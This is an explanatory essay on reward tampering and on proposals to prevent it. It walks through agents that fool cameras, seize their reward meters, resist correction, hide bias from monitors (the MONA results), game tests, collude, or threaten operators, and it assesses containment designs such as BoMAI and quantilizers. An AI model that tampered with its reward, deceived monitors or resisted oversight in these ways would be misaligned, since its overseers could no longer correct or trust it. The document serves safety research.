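Everitt and colleagues show the same difference on another grid, where the initial reward function favours rocks by mistake. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past the user. Certain tiles let the agent switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. The realistic agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The agent that ignores changes neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds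 as the user intended.

The same indifference means an agent that accepts corrections won't protect its reward function from accidents. For example, it would have no reason to shield the meter from a power surge that might scramble the program. Designers have to decide which worries them more, accidental damage or an agent that resists correction. For a superintelligent agent, resistance seems the greater danger, because people can repair an accident only if the agent lets them.

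Like the earlier theorem about realistic agents, these results don't cover cases where other people can read the reward function and respond to its contents. The results also require the function to score states of the world, not its own future contents. For the realistic agent, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next, or the agent might edit it just to learn from the technicians' reaction.

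### False inputs

A fixed scoring program doesn't prevent the agent from taping a photograph of a busy bench over the camera. If the meter scores the camera image, the current program gives the photograph a 1, so the agent values this plan at 100. Using the current program doesn't stop the agent's decisions from affecting the reward through the camera image.

One remedy is to base the reward on what the agent believes about the benches instead of on the image. The agent knows that it taped up a photograph, so it predicts that it will believe the benches are idle. The three designs value the same plans differently:

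| What the agent maximises | Run experiments | Rewrite the program, then do nothing | Tape up a photograph, then do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future readings | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Future images, scored by today's program | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Future beliefs, scored by today's program | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Basing rewards on an agent's beliefs is also difficult because the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that thinks one state is 90% likely and the other 10% likely. One version of its world model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then reward the opposite of what it should. The agent might also find beliefs that the reward function misinterprets and try to acquire them.

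To keep the agent from corrupting its beliefs, its designers can have it judge future beliefs by its present world model and plan as though later changes to the model would not affect its behaviour. The agent then has no reason to alter the model. But its observations must still sometimes reveal whether it has done the task, because its beliefs can't contain information it never received.

A reward function could instead depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If the agent can reliably do the task by acting in some fixed way, a function that rewards only that behaviour will never reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is impractical, since a designer who could write the function could usually program the behaviour directly.

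### Goals about a model of the world

The idea of rewarding beliefs comes from *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations. It then computes utility from the state of the environment according to that model, including parts it can't see directly. Such an agent has a reason to keep its observations accurate, because it needs them to choose well.

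Hibbard illustrates this with an environment of three hidden true-or-false variables that follow a repeating pattern. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them breaks the pattern. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a point whenever its action matches the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with values of its own.

While the agent watches the real variables, it can work out the third one exactly. If it blinds itself, it can't see the random changes as they accumulate. Under the example's rules, its guesses would be right only about 72% of the time after 70 blind steps and about 51% after 350, little better than a coin toss. Because the agent predicts this loss of accuracy, it leaves the box alone.

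This protection depends on the agent needing information. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable environment, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything. It would gain nothing by deluding itself, but it would have no particular reason not to. He supports the general claim with examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

The harder problem is connecting the goal to the agent's model of its world. The designers have to write the utility function before the agent learns what its world contains, so they supply descriptions for the agent to match with parts of its model later. Hibbard imagines a function that gives 1 when "John Smith is healthy", which works only if the model has parts that match John Smith and his health. If the agent finds no match, it may fail or continue searching.

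For the laboratory, the description would be something like "useful experiments completed". The agent's model might divide the world into chemicals, movements and electrical signals, with nothing that corresponds to usefulness. A partial match could be worse than none, because if the closest thing in the model were "experiments that the director praises", the agent would have a reason to manipulate the director, even while it observed the laboratory accurately.

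In his 2013 note, Hibbard answers that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer when the model lacks facts, but a model can predict events very well and still lack the concept the designers had in mind.

### Learning what to value

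If designers can't describe the goal, they might have the agent learn it. Soares's reason for trying this, in *The Value Learning Problem*, is that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed, and a formal specification could fit its programmers' intentions poorly. Daniel Dewey proposed value learning in his 2011 paper *Learning What to Value*. According to LessWrong's *value learning*, Dewey's agent resembles AIXI but considers many possible utility functions, each weighted by its probability given what the agent has seen and done.

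The agent values a possible future as

value of a future = Σ P(u, given that future) × u(that future)

where the sum covers every utility function u in the pool. It then chooses the action with the highest expected value over the futures that might follow. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich either to its owner's home or to the owner's workplace. The drone should update its utility function once it learns where the owner is.

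The formula uses the probabilities the agent would hold in each future, and those depend partly on its own actions. The agent may therefore be able to create evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a chess agent uses its reward only as evidence about what its principal wants. The agent gives a 2/3 probability to the principal valuing a loss at −1 and a 1/3 probability to +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way.

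On these probabilities, losing is worth −1/3, so the agent should stay neutral. But it can deliberately lose and make its reward sensor always read 1. A loss with a reward of 1 fits only the less likely goal, which is that the principal wants it to lose, so the agent would afterwards be certain of that goal. It therefore values this plan at 1 and carries it out.

An agent that treats its reward as evidence about its utility function still behaves exactly like a reward maximiser if it takes the reward at face value. When it updates on an observed reward, it keeps only the utility functions that assign the present state that same value, so its expected utility always equals the reward it sees.

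Everitt and Hutter propose restricting which actions the agent may take. In every state that an action might lead to, the probability the agent gives to observing each reward must match the probability implied by its beliefs about the goal alone. In the chess example, the agent knows that the fixed sensor will read 1, but its beliefs about the principal give a loss only a 1/3 chance of earning 1. Because these probabilities differ, the rule excludes the plan.

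The agent can still learn from what it observes. Deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change how much milk you expect to find, but seeing the milk should. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this rule the agent ranks actions by its current probabilities for the possible goals, so losing is again worth −1/3 and the agent stays neutral.

In a small test, an agent could choose among 20 states, 15 of which altered its reward signal. A standard reward maximiser always chose a state where the signal read 3, the maximum. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, and under most settings only the five states with an accurate signal were permitted.

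The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and extending it to longer sequences remains an open problem. The rule also permits some tampering, such as installing a sensor that always reads 0 in the chess example, which the agent has no reason to do but might do by accident. More seriously, the designers must provide starting probabilities for the possible goals that agree with the agent's own predictions whenever its sensors are accurate. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting these probabilities from a few situations in which the sensors are known to work, but they don't know how well approximations would work.

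In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies the same danger by asking how an agent's existing values can affect whether it is willing to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate what it is taught. He finds that designers can fully solve the problem for agents that assign probabilities to different utility functions, but warns that this requirement may be too restrictive.

Even a learner that never manipulates its lessons needs a suitable concept of what it is learning. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values and that the standard concept of preference is not enough. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) criticises inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of inferring what people want from what they do, for representing a person's values as a reward function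 over outcomes. Such a function leaves out why the person values each outcome. If the director wants clean benches only because dirt spoils experiments, an agent that learned to value clean benches for their own sake might stop the experiments that make them dirty.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the agent's goal is to satisfy a person's wishes, which the person knows but the agent doesn't. The agent treats the person's actions as evidence of what the person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a version in 2016 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

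Suppose the laboratory's agent thinks it equally likely that the director wants drug trials or materials tests. The right choice is worth 0.6 per step and the wrong one is worth nothing. Guessing is worth 30 on average, while taking one step to ask is worth 0.99 × 60, or about 59, so the agent should ask. It gains nothing from jamming the meter, because that doesn't change what the director wants.

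A causal influence diagram shows that the director's wishes affect the reward, but the agent can affect only the information it gets about those wishes, not the wishes themselves. Under assumptions like those for the current-reward-function agent, Everitt and colleagues show that the agent's only reason to influence this information is to make it more revealing.

That motive can still cause harm. An agent that wanted very reliable information could interrogate the director by force. Designers would have to give the agent some other reason to avoid coercion, such as an expectation that the director doesn't want it.

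The design also depends on an assumption about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. The agent never observes those wishes, so it can't learn this connection from experience within the model, and the designer has to specify it. A common choice is to assume that the better an action serves people's wishes, the more often they take it. This assumption doesn't apply to messages the agent has forged. If the agent treated every instruction in the log as the director's own, it could write one that praised idle benches and then believe it.

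An error in this assumption can also make the agent ignore a genuine correction. If it wrongly concludes that the director presses the stop button at random when tired, it will treat a late-night press as uninformative and continue. The design can't simply forbid the agent from ignoring the button, because that is the right response when a press is accidental.

In another approach, the designers specify a harmless policy, such as waiting in a corner. The agent predicts which reward function the technicians would have installed if it had followed that policy, and maximises that function. Flattering or threatening the technicians no longer helps the agent, because it doesn't change what they would have done without the agent's influence.

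This approach doesn't require the designer to specify how behaviour reflects wishes, as long as the agent can learn how people update its reward function. But the agent has to make good predictions about events that never happen. It may also ignore a real correction that the technicians would not have made in the imagined case. If they change the program because the agent has damaged a bench, it might ignore the change because it would not have damaged the bench if it had waited in the corner.

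As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent could plan as though changes to its learning process would not affect its later behaviour. It would then have no reason to stop people from replacing that process with a fixed reward function if the learning went wrong.

### When no signal can be trusted

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no learner can guarantee good results without some reason to think that its evidence reflects the true goal. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent observes a reward that may differ from it. They measure results by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than one that knew the true rewards.

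Suppose the laboratory's agent observes a reward of 0.6 for experiments and 1 for idling with a photograph over the camera. The true rewards may be 0.6 and 0. But if rewards can be corrupted in any way, the same observations fit equally well with a world in which each of those true rewards is subtracted from 1, so that experiments are worth 0.4 and idling with the photograph is worth 1.

| Behaviour over 100 steps | True reward if the photograph is worth 0 | True reward in the mirror world | Worst regret |
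|---|---|---|---|
| Run experiments | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Use the photograph | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Half and half | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Each row's two totals add up to 100, so any gain in one world is a loss in the other. No strategy can guarantee a regret below 30, half the worst possible value of 60. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can guarantee a regret below half the worst possible value when both the true reward and the corruption can take any form. More intelligence doesn't help, because the observations in the two worlds are identical.

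Agents can do almost as badly as possible even when corruption is rare. The paper constructs cases in which only two states can be corrupt and most states have high true reward, yet with 100 risky states the average regret can reach 0.99 per step. This holds both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for one that uses it only as evidence about true reward. The second agent settles on the state whose observed reward looks best to it, and in the worst case that state is corrupt.

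If an agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, it never gets independent evidence against a false score. For example, it learns the reward for standing behind a taped camera only while the camera is taped. Richer feedback can provide that evidence by letting the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. The director could, for instance, evaluate a written description of the taped camera while the real camera is uncovered.

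If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of any state it can check from more than 2q others. With one corrupt state, it needs three reports, so that two accurate ones outnumber a false one. A single report is enough if it comes from a state the designers know to be safe. When every state meets one of these conditions, an agent can find the true reward function in finite time, and its average regret then falls towards zero.

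A finite time can still be very long. For an agent that explores at random, the proof gives a bound of about 20 million steps in an environment with 10 states, two actions and an average journey of at most five steps between any two states. A better explorer could be much faster, but it would still have to visit enough states to compare their reports, and some of those states might be dangerous.

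Everitt and colleagues consider stories and careful human evaluations safer sources than a supervisor's actions. A story can describe almost any situation, whereas an action mostly reveals which of the available options the supervisor prefers. An agent could still find a place where it hears only stories that praise it. People may also make the same mistake in every report, and a majority vote would then confirm the mistake. A superintelligent agent might be able to influence all its sources, and the limit on corrupt states would then no longer hold.

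### Judging one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea of separate feedback to training. In approval-based training, a person rates how good an action is, and the agent tries to get a high rating for each action without counting later ratings. Usually the person rates the action the agent has just taken. With decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and asks for a rating of another, which it samples separately.

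Suppose the director would give 0.6 for an experiment and 0 for taping over the camera, but the system records a 1 for every question while the camera is covered. Training on ordinary approval then favours taping, which earns 1, over experiments, which earn 0.6.

Suppose an agent trained with decoupled approval tapes over the camera 10% of the time. Questions about experiments then receive an average approval of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and questions about taping receive 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. Tampering raises both averages by making some answers false, but false answers are no more common for questions about taping than for questions about experiments. Experiments still have the higher average, so training makes them more common and taping rarer.

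The advantage shrinks as tampering becomes more common. If the agent tapes over the camera 90% of the time, the averages are 0.96 and 0.90. If it always does so, the averages are equal. Training therefore has to start with an agent that rarely tampers.

Tampering is more dangerous when its effect depends on the question. Suppose covering the camera also made the system record 1 for every question about taping and 0 for every question about experiments. Training would then favour taping once the agent did it more than 37.5% of the time. An agent that understood the procedure could corrupt the record this way on purpose if it wanted taping to become more common for some other reason.

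The person must also judge actions by their long-term consequences, since the agent doesn't add up future approval. In the simulations of Uesato and colleagues, a network from a separate agent made these judgements instead of a person. A human director might approve a step whose danger only becomes clear months later, and decoupling does not improve that judgement.

For comparison, the researchers also trained an agent that was penalised whenever a neural network detected tampering. Such a detector learns from labelled examples of tampering, so it might miss a new method. Decoupled approval doesn't need a list of forbidden methods, which is a considerable advantage if the agent can find methods its designers didn't foresee.

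### From small agents to large models

The evidence for current-reward-function optimisation, Hibbard's utility functions, value learning with restricted actions and decoupled approval comes from proofs, grid environments, small mathematical models and simulated agents. It doesn't include tests on large language models.

Developers use a related idea on a large scale when they train a reward function on human judgements and then use that function to train a language model. As in value learning, people's judgements supply the goal. But this training rewards whatever the learned function scores highly, so the model can still gain by exploiting the function's mistakes or the raters' weaknesses. The model isn't required to be uncertain about what people want or to ask them.

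Africa and Ting's experiment on self-grading is a closer test of separating a model from its reward. It shows that removing a model's control over its reward can work in small language models, but it doesn't test whether a model can have that control and not want to use it.

The other designs are hard to apply to language models because they specify what a planning agent maximises. A designer can write "score future states with today's program" into an agent on a grid, but a language model has no equivalent line to edit. Everitt and colleagues analyse only the objective that designers set, not the goals that a trained network might acquire. A developer could choose an objective that gives no reason to tamper and still end up with a model that has learned to pursue high scores or some other goal.

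## Can a reward maximiser be kept from expanding?

If developers can't be sure that a system won't seek reward, they could try to make its reward-seeking harmless. Under several proposals, an agent may still tamper with its reward meter if it can, but it would have too little to gain from land and power stations, or no way to reach them. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about several recent approaches, including myopia, imitation learning, quantilization and risk aversion, and Cohen explained several of these concerns to Hear This Idea.

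### Shorter horizons

A myopic agent cares about less of the future, so it has less to protect. Suppose the laboratory's agent has jammed the meter at 1, counts only the next 1,000 rewards without discounting, and has a one-in-a-million chance per step of losing its reward for good. Its expected total is about 999.5, so removing every danger would add only about 0.5. For a horizon of n steps and a small risk h,

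gain from removing all risk ≈ h × n²/2

With a horizon of 100 steps, the gain falls to about 0.005. It disappears only for an agent that counts no reward beyond the present step. As with discounting, even a small gain is worth pursuing if the defences don't reduce the agent's reward, but it would have to finish them within its horizon.

A short horizon gives an agent little reason to prepare for comets, but it does less to prevent small acts of resistance. If there is a 1% risk at each step that people will find the jammed meter, an agent that counts 100 steps expects a total reward of only about 63. It could gain up to 37 by protecting the meter, so it may well lock the laboratory door.

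Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would take over the world, but he worries that it might break the clock that ends the hour. Designers would then have to ask how long it takes to break the clock, which could be much less time than it takes to seize power. This worry applies to an agent that counts rewards until a timer rings, but not to one that counts a fixed number of rewards, because it would gain nothing by stopping the timer.

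Self-modification is a subtler problem. An agent that cares only about reward in the next hour, and judges edits by that goal, has no reason to lengthen its horizon, because a far-sighted successor might sacrifice some of that reward. But it also has no reason to prevent an edit that takes effect after the hour is over, so it won't protect its short horizon as a far-sighted agent protects its goal. The short horizon also makes the agent less useful, since it won't plan long projects by itself.

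### An agent in a locked room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step.

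Suppose the laboratory's agent works in such a room in episodes of 100 steps, and the director gives it a reward of 0.6 per step for useful advice. A full episode is worth 60. If the agent persuades the director to leave after 40 steps, it gets only 24. It might also persuade him to seize a power station once he is outside, but by then all the rewards it is maximising are fixed.

The agent can still learn from all its earlier episodes, because limiting how far ahead it seeks reward doesn't limit how much past experience it can use. A human mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, more often when the agent expects to learn more from the mentor. Cohen and his co-authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor and that its need for the mentor falls towards zero.

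However, the computer stores the finished episode's rewards in a memory cell. The agent might consider whether the operator, after leaving, could start a process that alters that cell. As with the magic box, the agent can't tell from a history without tampering whether reward is what the operator typed or what the cell holds. If its model says reward is what the cell holds, the agent has a reason to influence the outside world.

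Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to give less starting weight to models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra memory cell multiplies a model's weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, needing 20 more cells cuts a model's weight to about a millionth. A model that also tracks the outside world during the episode should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only models in which it can't raise its episode's reward through the outside world.

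The proof assumes that any accurate model with the dangerous belief needs more memory than the true model. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, where the memory use of successful agents grew with the size of the environment. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, which rules out self-modification. An agent that could rewrite its program could remove both the memory penalty and the short horizon.

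The result also concerns the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it understands the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans. A drawback of a very small β is that it also lowers the starting weight of the true model, which needs some memory too, and this raises their upper limit on the use of the mentor.

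BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Its designers consider this tolerable because people can keep adjusting a system that can't cause a catastrophe. For instance, they could ask in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. The designers worry more about blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside its box. But it can act there only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving the box.

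This works well against a threat that the operator recognises. It works less well against dangerous advice that he follows because it sounds impressive, although the agent would have no reason to design such advice to gain power.

The main drawback is that BoMAI can only be useful through what the person in the room understands. It couldn't run the laboratory, for example, only advise somebody who does. It also needs far more computing power than any real computer has, because it has to simulate the whole world under a vast number of models.

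### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a short-sighted training method that works with language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action if reward follows later. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

reward for this step + overseer's approval of where the step leads

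The overseer predicts how useful the step will be before seeing its results. A model can therefore learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look good to the overseer in advance. The director may approve the laboratory agent's request for a better microscope because he sees how it would help. But if the agent requests control of the door locks as the first move in a plan to jam the meter, the reward from the jammed meter never strengthens that move.

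The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

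Over ten training runs, the model learned under ordinary training to write correct but trivial tests, then poor programs that passed them. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on independent tests. The problems were so easy for Gemini that the researchers had to tell it to behave like a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

In the second setting, the model made decisions on invented loan applications. The applicant's finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, and the applicant's nationality predicted it 100% of the time. The model first had to rewrite each application without the nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then made its decision from the rewritten text.

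Ordinary training and MONA both kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 out of 1. But the model given ordinary training scored higher than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English rather than Welsh, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as the finances alone allowed, and the same change did not affect its score.

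The monitor may not have caused this concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed a sign and so rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still learned to use tone through ordinary training. They think the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality from the start.

The third setting comes closest to wireheading. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can push in two boxes if it blocks the camera's view. If the agent doesn't discount future reward, the second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over a long horizon learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but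 they could still find one that gave good results without tampering.

A fourth experiment, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive because ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

Approval has to be based on a prediction rather than the outcome. In the loan task, the researchers also had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and based approval on the result. The model learned to influence the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned. MONA also cannot prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The model may also try to mislead the overseer about the current step. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step small enough to judge accurately.

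MONA's drawback is that the model won't learn good plans that its overseer can't understand. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, partly because these can do only limited harm. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and their judgement looks less sound now.

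Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted network. *Open Problems with Myopia* warns that training might produce a deceptively aligned agent, which behaves well because that serves some other goal. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model might carry out a long plan that training never rewarded. If such a model could edit its own training code, MONA wouldn't protect against it, because MONA is part of that code.

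### Enough reward

If only the reward at each step is limited, the agent still has a reason to protect its rewards from later steps. Designers could also limit the total, so that points beyond 50 have no value to the agent. At 0.6 points per step, it would reach that limit after 84 steps of honest work, and building a fortress after that would gain it nothing. Bostrom's doubt about fixed targets still applies, since an agent that was slightly unsure of its count could keep checking it. The agent would also have no reason to work after step 84.

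Satisficing is a looser rule that lets the agent accept any plan whose expected total reward is above some threshold. Suppose the laboratory's agent has its usual discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 50. Running experiments is worth 60, so it passes. A takeover with a 99% chance of success is worth 99, so it passes too. Because the rule allows both plans, safety depends on which one the agent finds first.

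Self-modification makes this worse. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that passes its threshold, including building a successor that maximises reward, so it could turn itself into a maximiser. Such a plan might be easier to find than a good series of experiments. The agent's owners would also have given up any work better than the threshold requires.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2015, limits the agent to things that people already do. It starts with the range of ordinary human actions and how often people take each one. It then ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

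Suppose technicians have 10,000 equally common ways of spending a day in the laboratory, one of which is to jam the meter. A maximiser would be certain to jam it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose at random from the best 100 options, which include jamming the meter, so its chance of doing so would be one in 100, compared with one in 10,000 for the technicians.

The same limit holds in general. The actions that the quantilizer keeps make up a fraction q of ordinary behaviour, so it multiplies the chance of each by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. Therefore

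expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

*When to use quantilization* addresses the case where designers can state only part of what they value. All they know about the unstated part is that people's ordinary actions lose at most k through it, on average. If that part can only subtract value, a quantilizer loses at most k/q through it, on average. The table illustrates this with k at 0.001 and invented scores for the laboratory.

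| Fraction q | Average stated reward | Largest average hidden loss | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary behaviour) | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.599 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 1 | −0.05 |

A smaller q brings more of the stated reward, but past a certain point the possible harm grows faster than the reward. Designers have to give up the difference in usefulness between the best ordinary plans and the best possible one.

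The guarantee weakens if the agent chooses each step separately. With q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, the chance of a harmful sequence could be up to 10¹⁰ times the ordinary chance, compared with at most 10 times if the agent chooses one whole plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to choosing a whole policy for a process with many steps, and treats the hidden harm as an unknown penalty in the reward. It shows that the policy needs to depend only on the present state, not the whole history.

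Cohen thinks that with an exact model of human behaviour, even a q of one in a trillion would be useful and unlikely to lead to a takeover. But a real model can't predict with certainty what a person would do in a new situation, so it has to assign some small probability to actions that no person would take. If these actions make up 2% of its predictions, the best 1% could consist entirely of them, and the quantilizer would in effect be a maximiser.

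To solve this, he proposes a model that leaves some probability unassigned and requests more demonstrations from people when it is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues raise the more practical doubt that it is hard to choose the right fraction and range of ordinary behaviour.

Self-modification is a danger with a quantilizer to the extent that people do something equivalent, and programmers do sometimes write programs that maximise a score. If one ordinary day in 10,000 included starting such a program with access to the meter, and that day ranked in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose it one time in 100.

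A quantilizer with q set to 1 imitates people, which is the option Cohen prefers. He argues that no person has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would have made an obvious mistake. He acknowledges that not everyone in AI safety agrees. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an example of such a mistake, in which an agent sees a person buy paperclips, concludes that people acquire paperclips, and turns the universe into them. The example is extreme, but an imitator's safety depends on how well it predicts people in unfamiliar situations. Imitation also gives up most of the hope of doing better than people.

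### Expecting the worst

A pessimistic agent tries to avoid harm by distrusting actions whose results it hasn't seen. It keeps several models of the world that fit its experience, scores each plan by the lowest reward any model predicts for it, and picks the plan with the highest score.

Suppose the laboratory's agent has three equally likely models. Experiments are worth 60, 58 and 55 under these models, and taping over the camera is worth 100, 100 and 0, because in the third model the technicians respond to the taping by shutting the agent down. An ordinary reward maximiser would tape over the camera, since taping is worth about 67 on average and experiments about 58. The pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, which are 0 for taping and 55 for experiments, and keeps experimenting. It would also reject most plans for expansion, since at least one plausible model is likely to predict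 that they end badly.

If every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it. It then sees that the mentor's actions don't lead to disaster and can rely on them later. Cohen says such an agent eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor, and he expects it to do better. However, this approach takes up the mentor's time, and the agent may miss excellent new plans because it is too cautious to try them.

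Self-modification is less of a problem for a pessimistic agent than for a satisficing one, because a new edit to its own program is itself an untested action. But the agent's models would have to include the possible effects of the edit. If its program were fixed in those models, pessimism about the outside world wouldn't help.

The method is hard to put into practice. When Cohen spoke to Hear This Idea, he was stuck on making a pessimistic learner run efficiently. He was more hopeful about RAMBO, a system by Marc Rigter and colleagues that learns from a fixed set of past data. RAMBO trains a neural network to find the policy with the most reward, while training its model of the world to produce the least reward that still fits the data. Cohen considers it plausible that a much larger version, which nobody has built, could be a safe agent of superhuman ability.

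### Paying the agent off

People could also give a reward-seeking agent most of what it wants, which would take almost no resources because a bounded reward is only a number. Suppose the laboratory promises its agent at least 0.95 per step if it leaves the meter alone, with the last 0.05 depending on its work. Experiments that used to earn 0.6 now earn 0.98, and the agent's total rises from 60 to 98. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it should now attempt one only if the chance of success is above 98%, up from 60% before.

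The offer weakens the agent's incentive to do good work. The agent earns 0.95 for being idle, so doing its experiments adds only 0.03 per step rather than 0.6, and a small distraction could outweigh that gain.

The agent must also trust the offer. If it expects a 1% chance per step that the laboratory will retire it and stop the reward, the offer is worth only about 49, and a takeover with a 50% chance of success looks better. The laboratory could promise to continue the reward after retirement, but the agent would have to believe that too. No such offer would satisfy an agent that doesn't discount the future, because it could never have enough security.

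A model that cares only about passing its current test would be much easier to satisfy. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks. A test that gave full marks for correctly reporting that a task was impossible might have removed much of their motive. But if the test couldn't distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, agents would learn to report the hard ones as impossible too.

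Self-modification wouldn't undo the bargain for an agent that judges edits by its present goal, because it would have no reason to make itself want more. However, an advanced agent could make the same kind of offer to other machines. Cohen considers a plan to have somewhat superhuman AIs guard a more capable one. The capable agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and guards that also want reward would have no reason to refuse. Two agents of similar power could share defences, since a system that deflects comets would protect both agents' rewards.

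### Building something other than an agent

Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions with explicit probabilities. It would have no goal in the world, so it would have no reason to take over land or energy. It could help scientists or check what other AI agents propose to do and block anything too likely to cause harm.

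Like BoMAI, it would leave people to carry out its advice, which makes it less useful than a machine that does the work. People could also easily turn it back into an agent. If somebody repeatedly asked it which action would raise the meter most and connected its answers to a robot, the combination would pursue reward without the system having to modify itself. Designers would have to make sure that training didn't favour answers that come true because people believe them.

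In 2024 Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed in *Science* that governments should bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argued that safety tests can't rule out a treacherous turn. The proposal would allow short-horizon agents and systems that don't plan.

No law in force in October 2026 appears to bar developers from training agents that plan over long horizons. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain forms of social scoring, and requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Neither law limits how far ahead a developer can train an agent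 to plan.

A ban on AI systems that plan over long periods would sacrifice a lot of value, because a machine that can manage a project for months is more useful than one that needs a new instruction every hour. The ban would also have to cover programs that AI systems write, or a permitted system could build a forbidden one. Regulators would need a way to recognise long-term planning in a trained network. They can check the time horizon that a developer used in training, but the trained network may plan over a different one.
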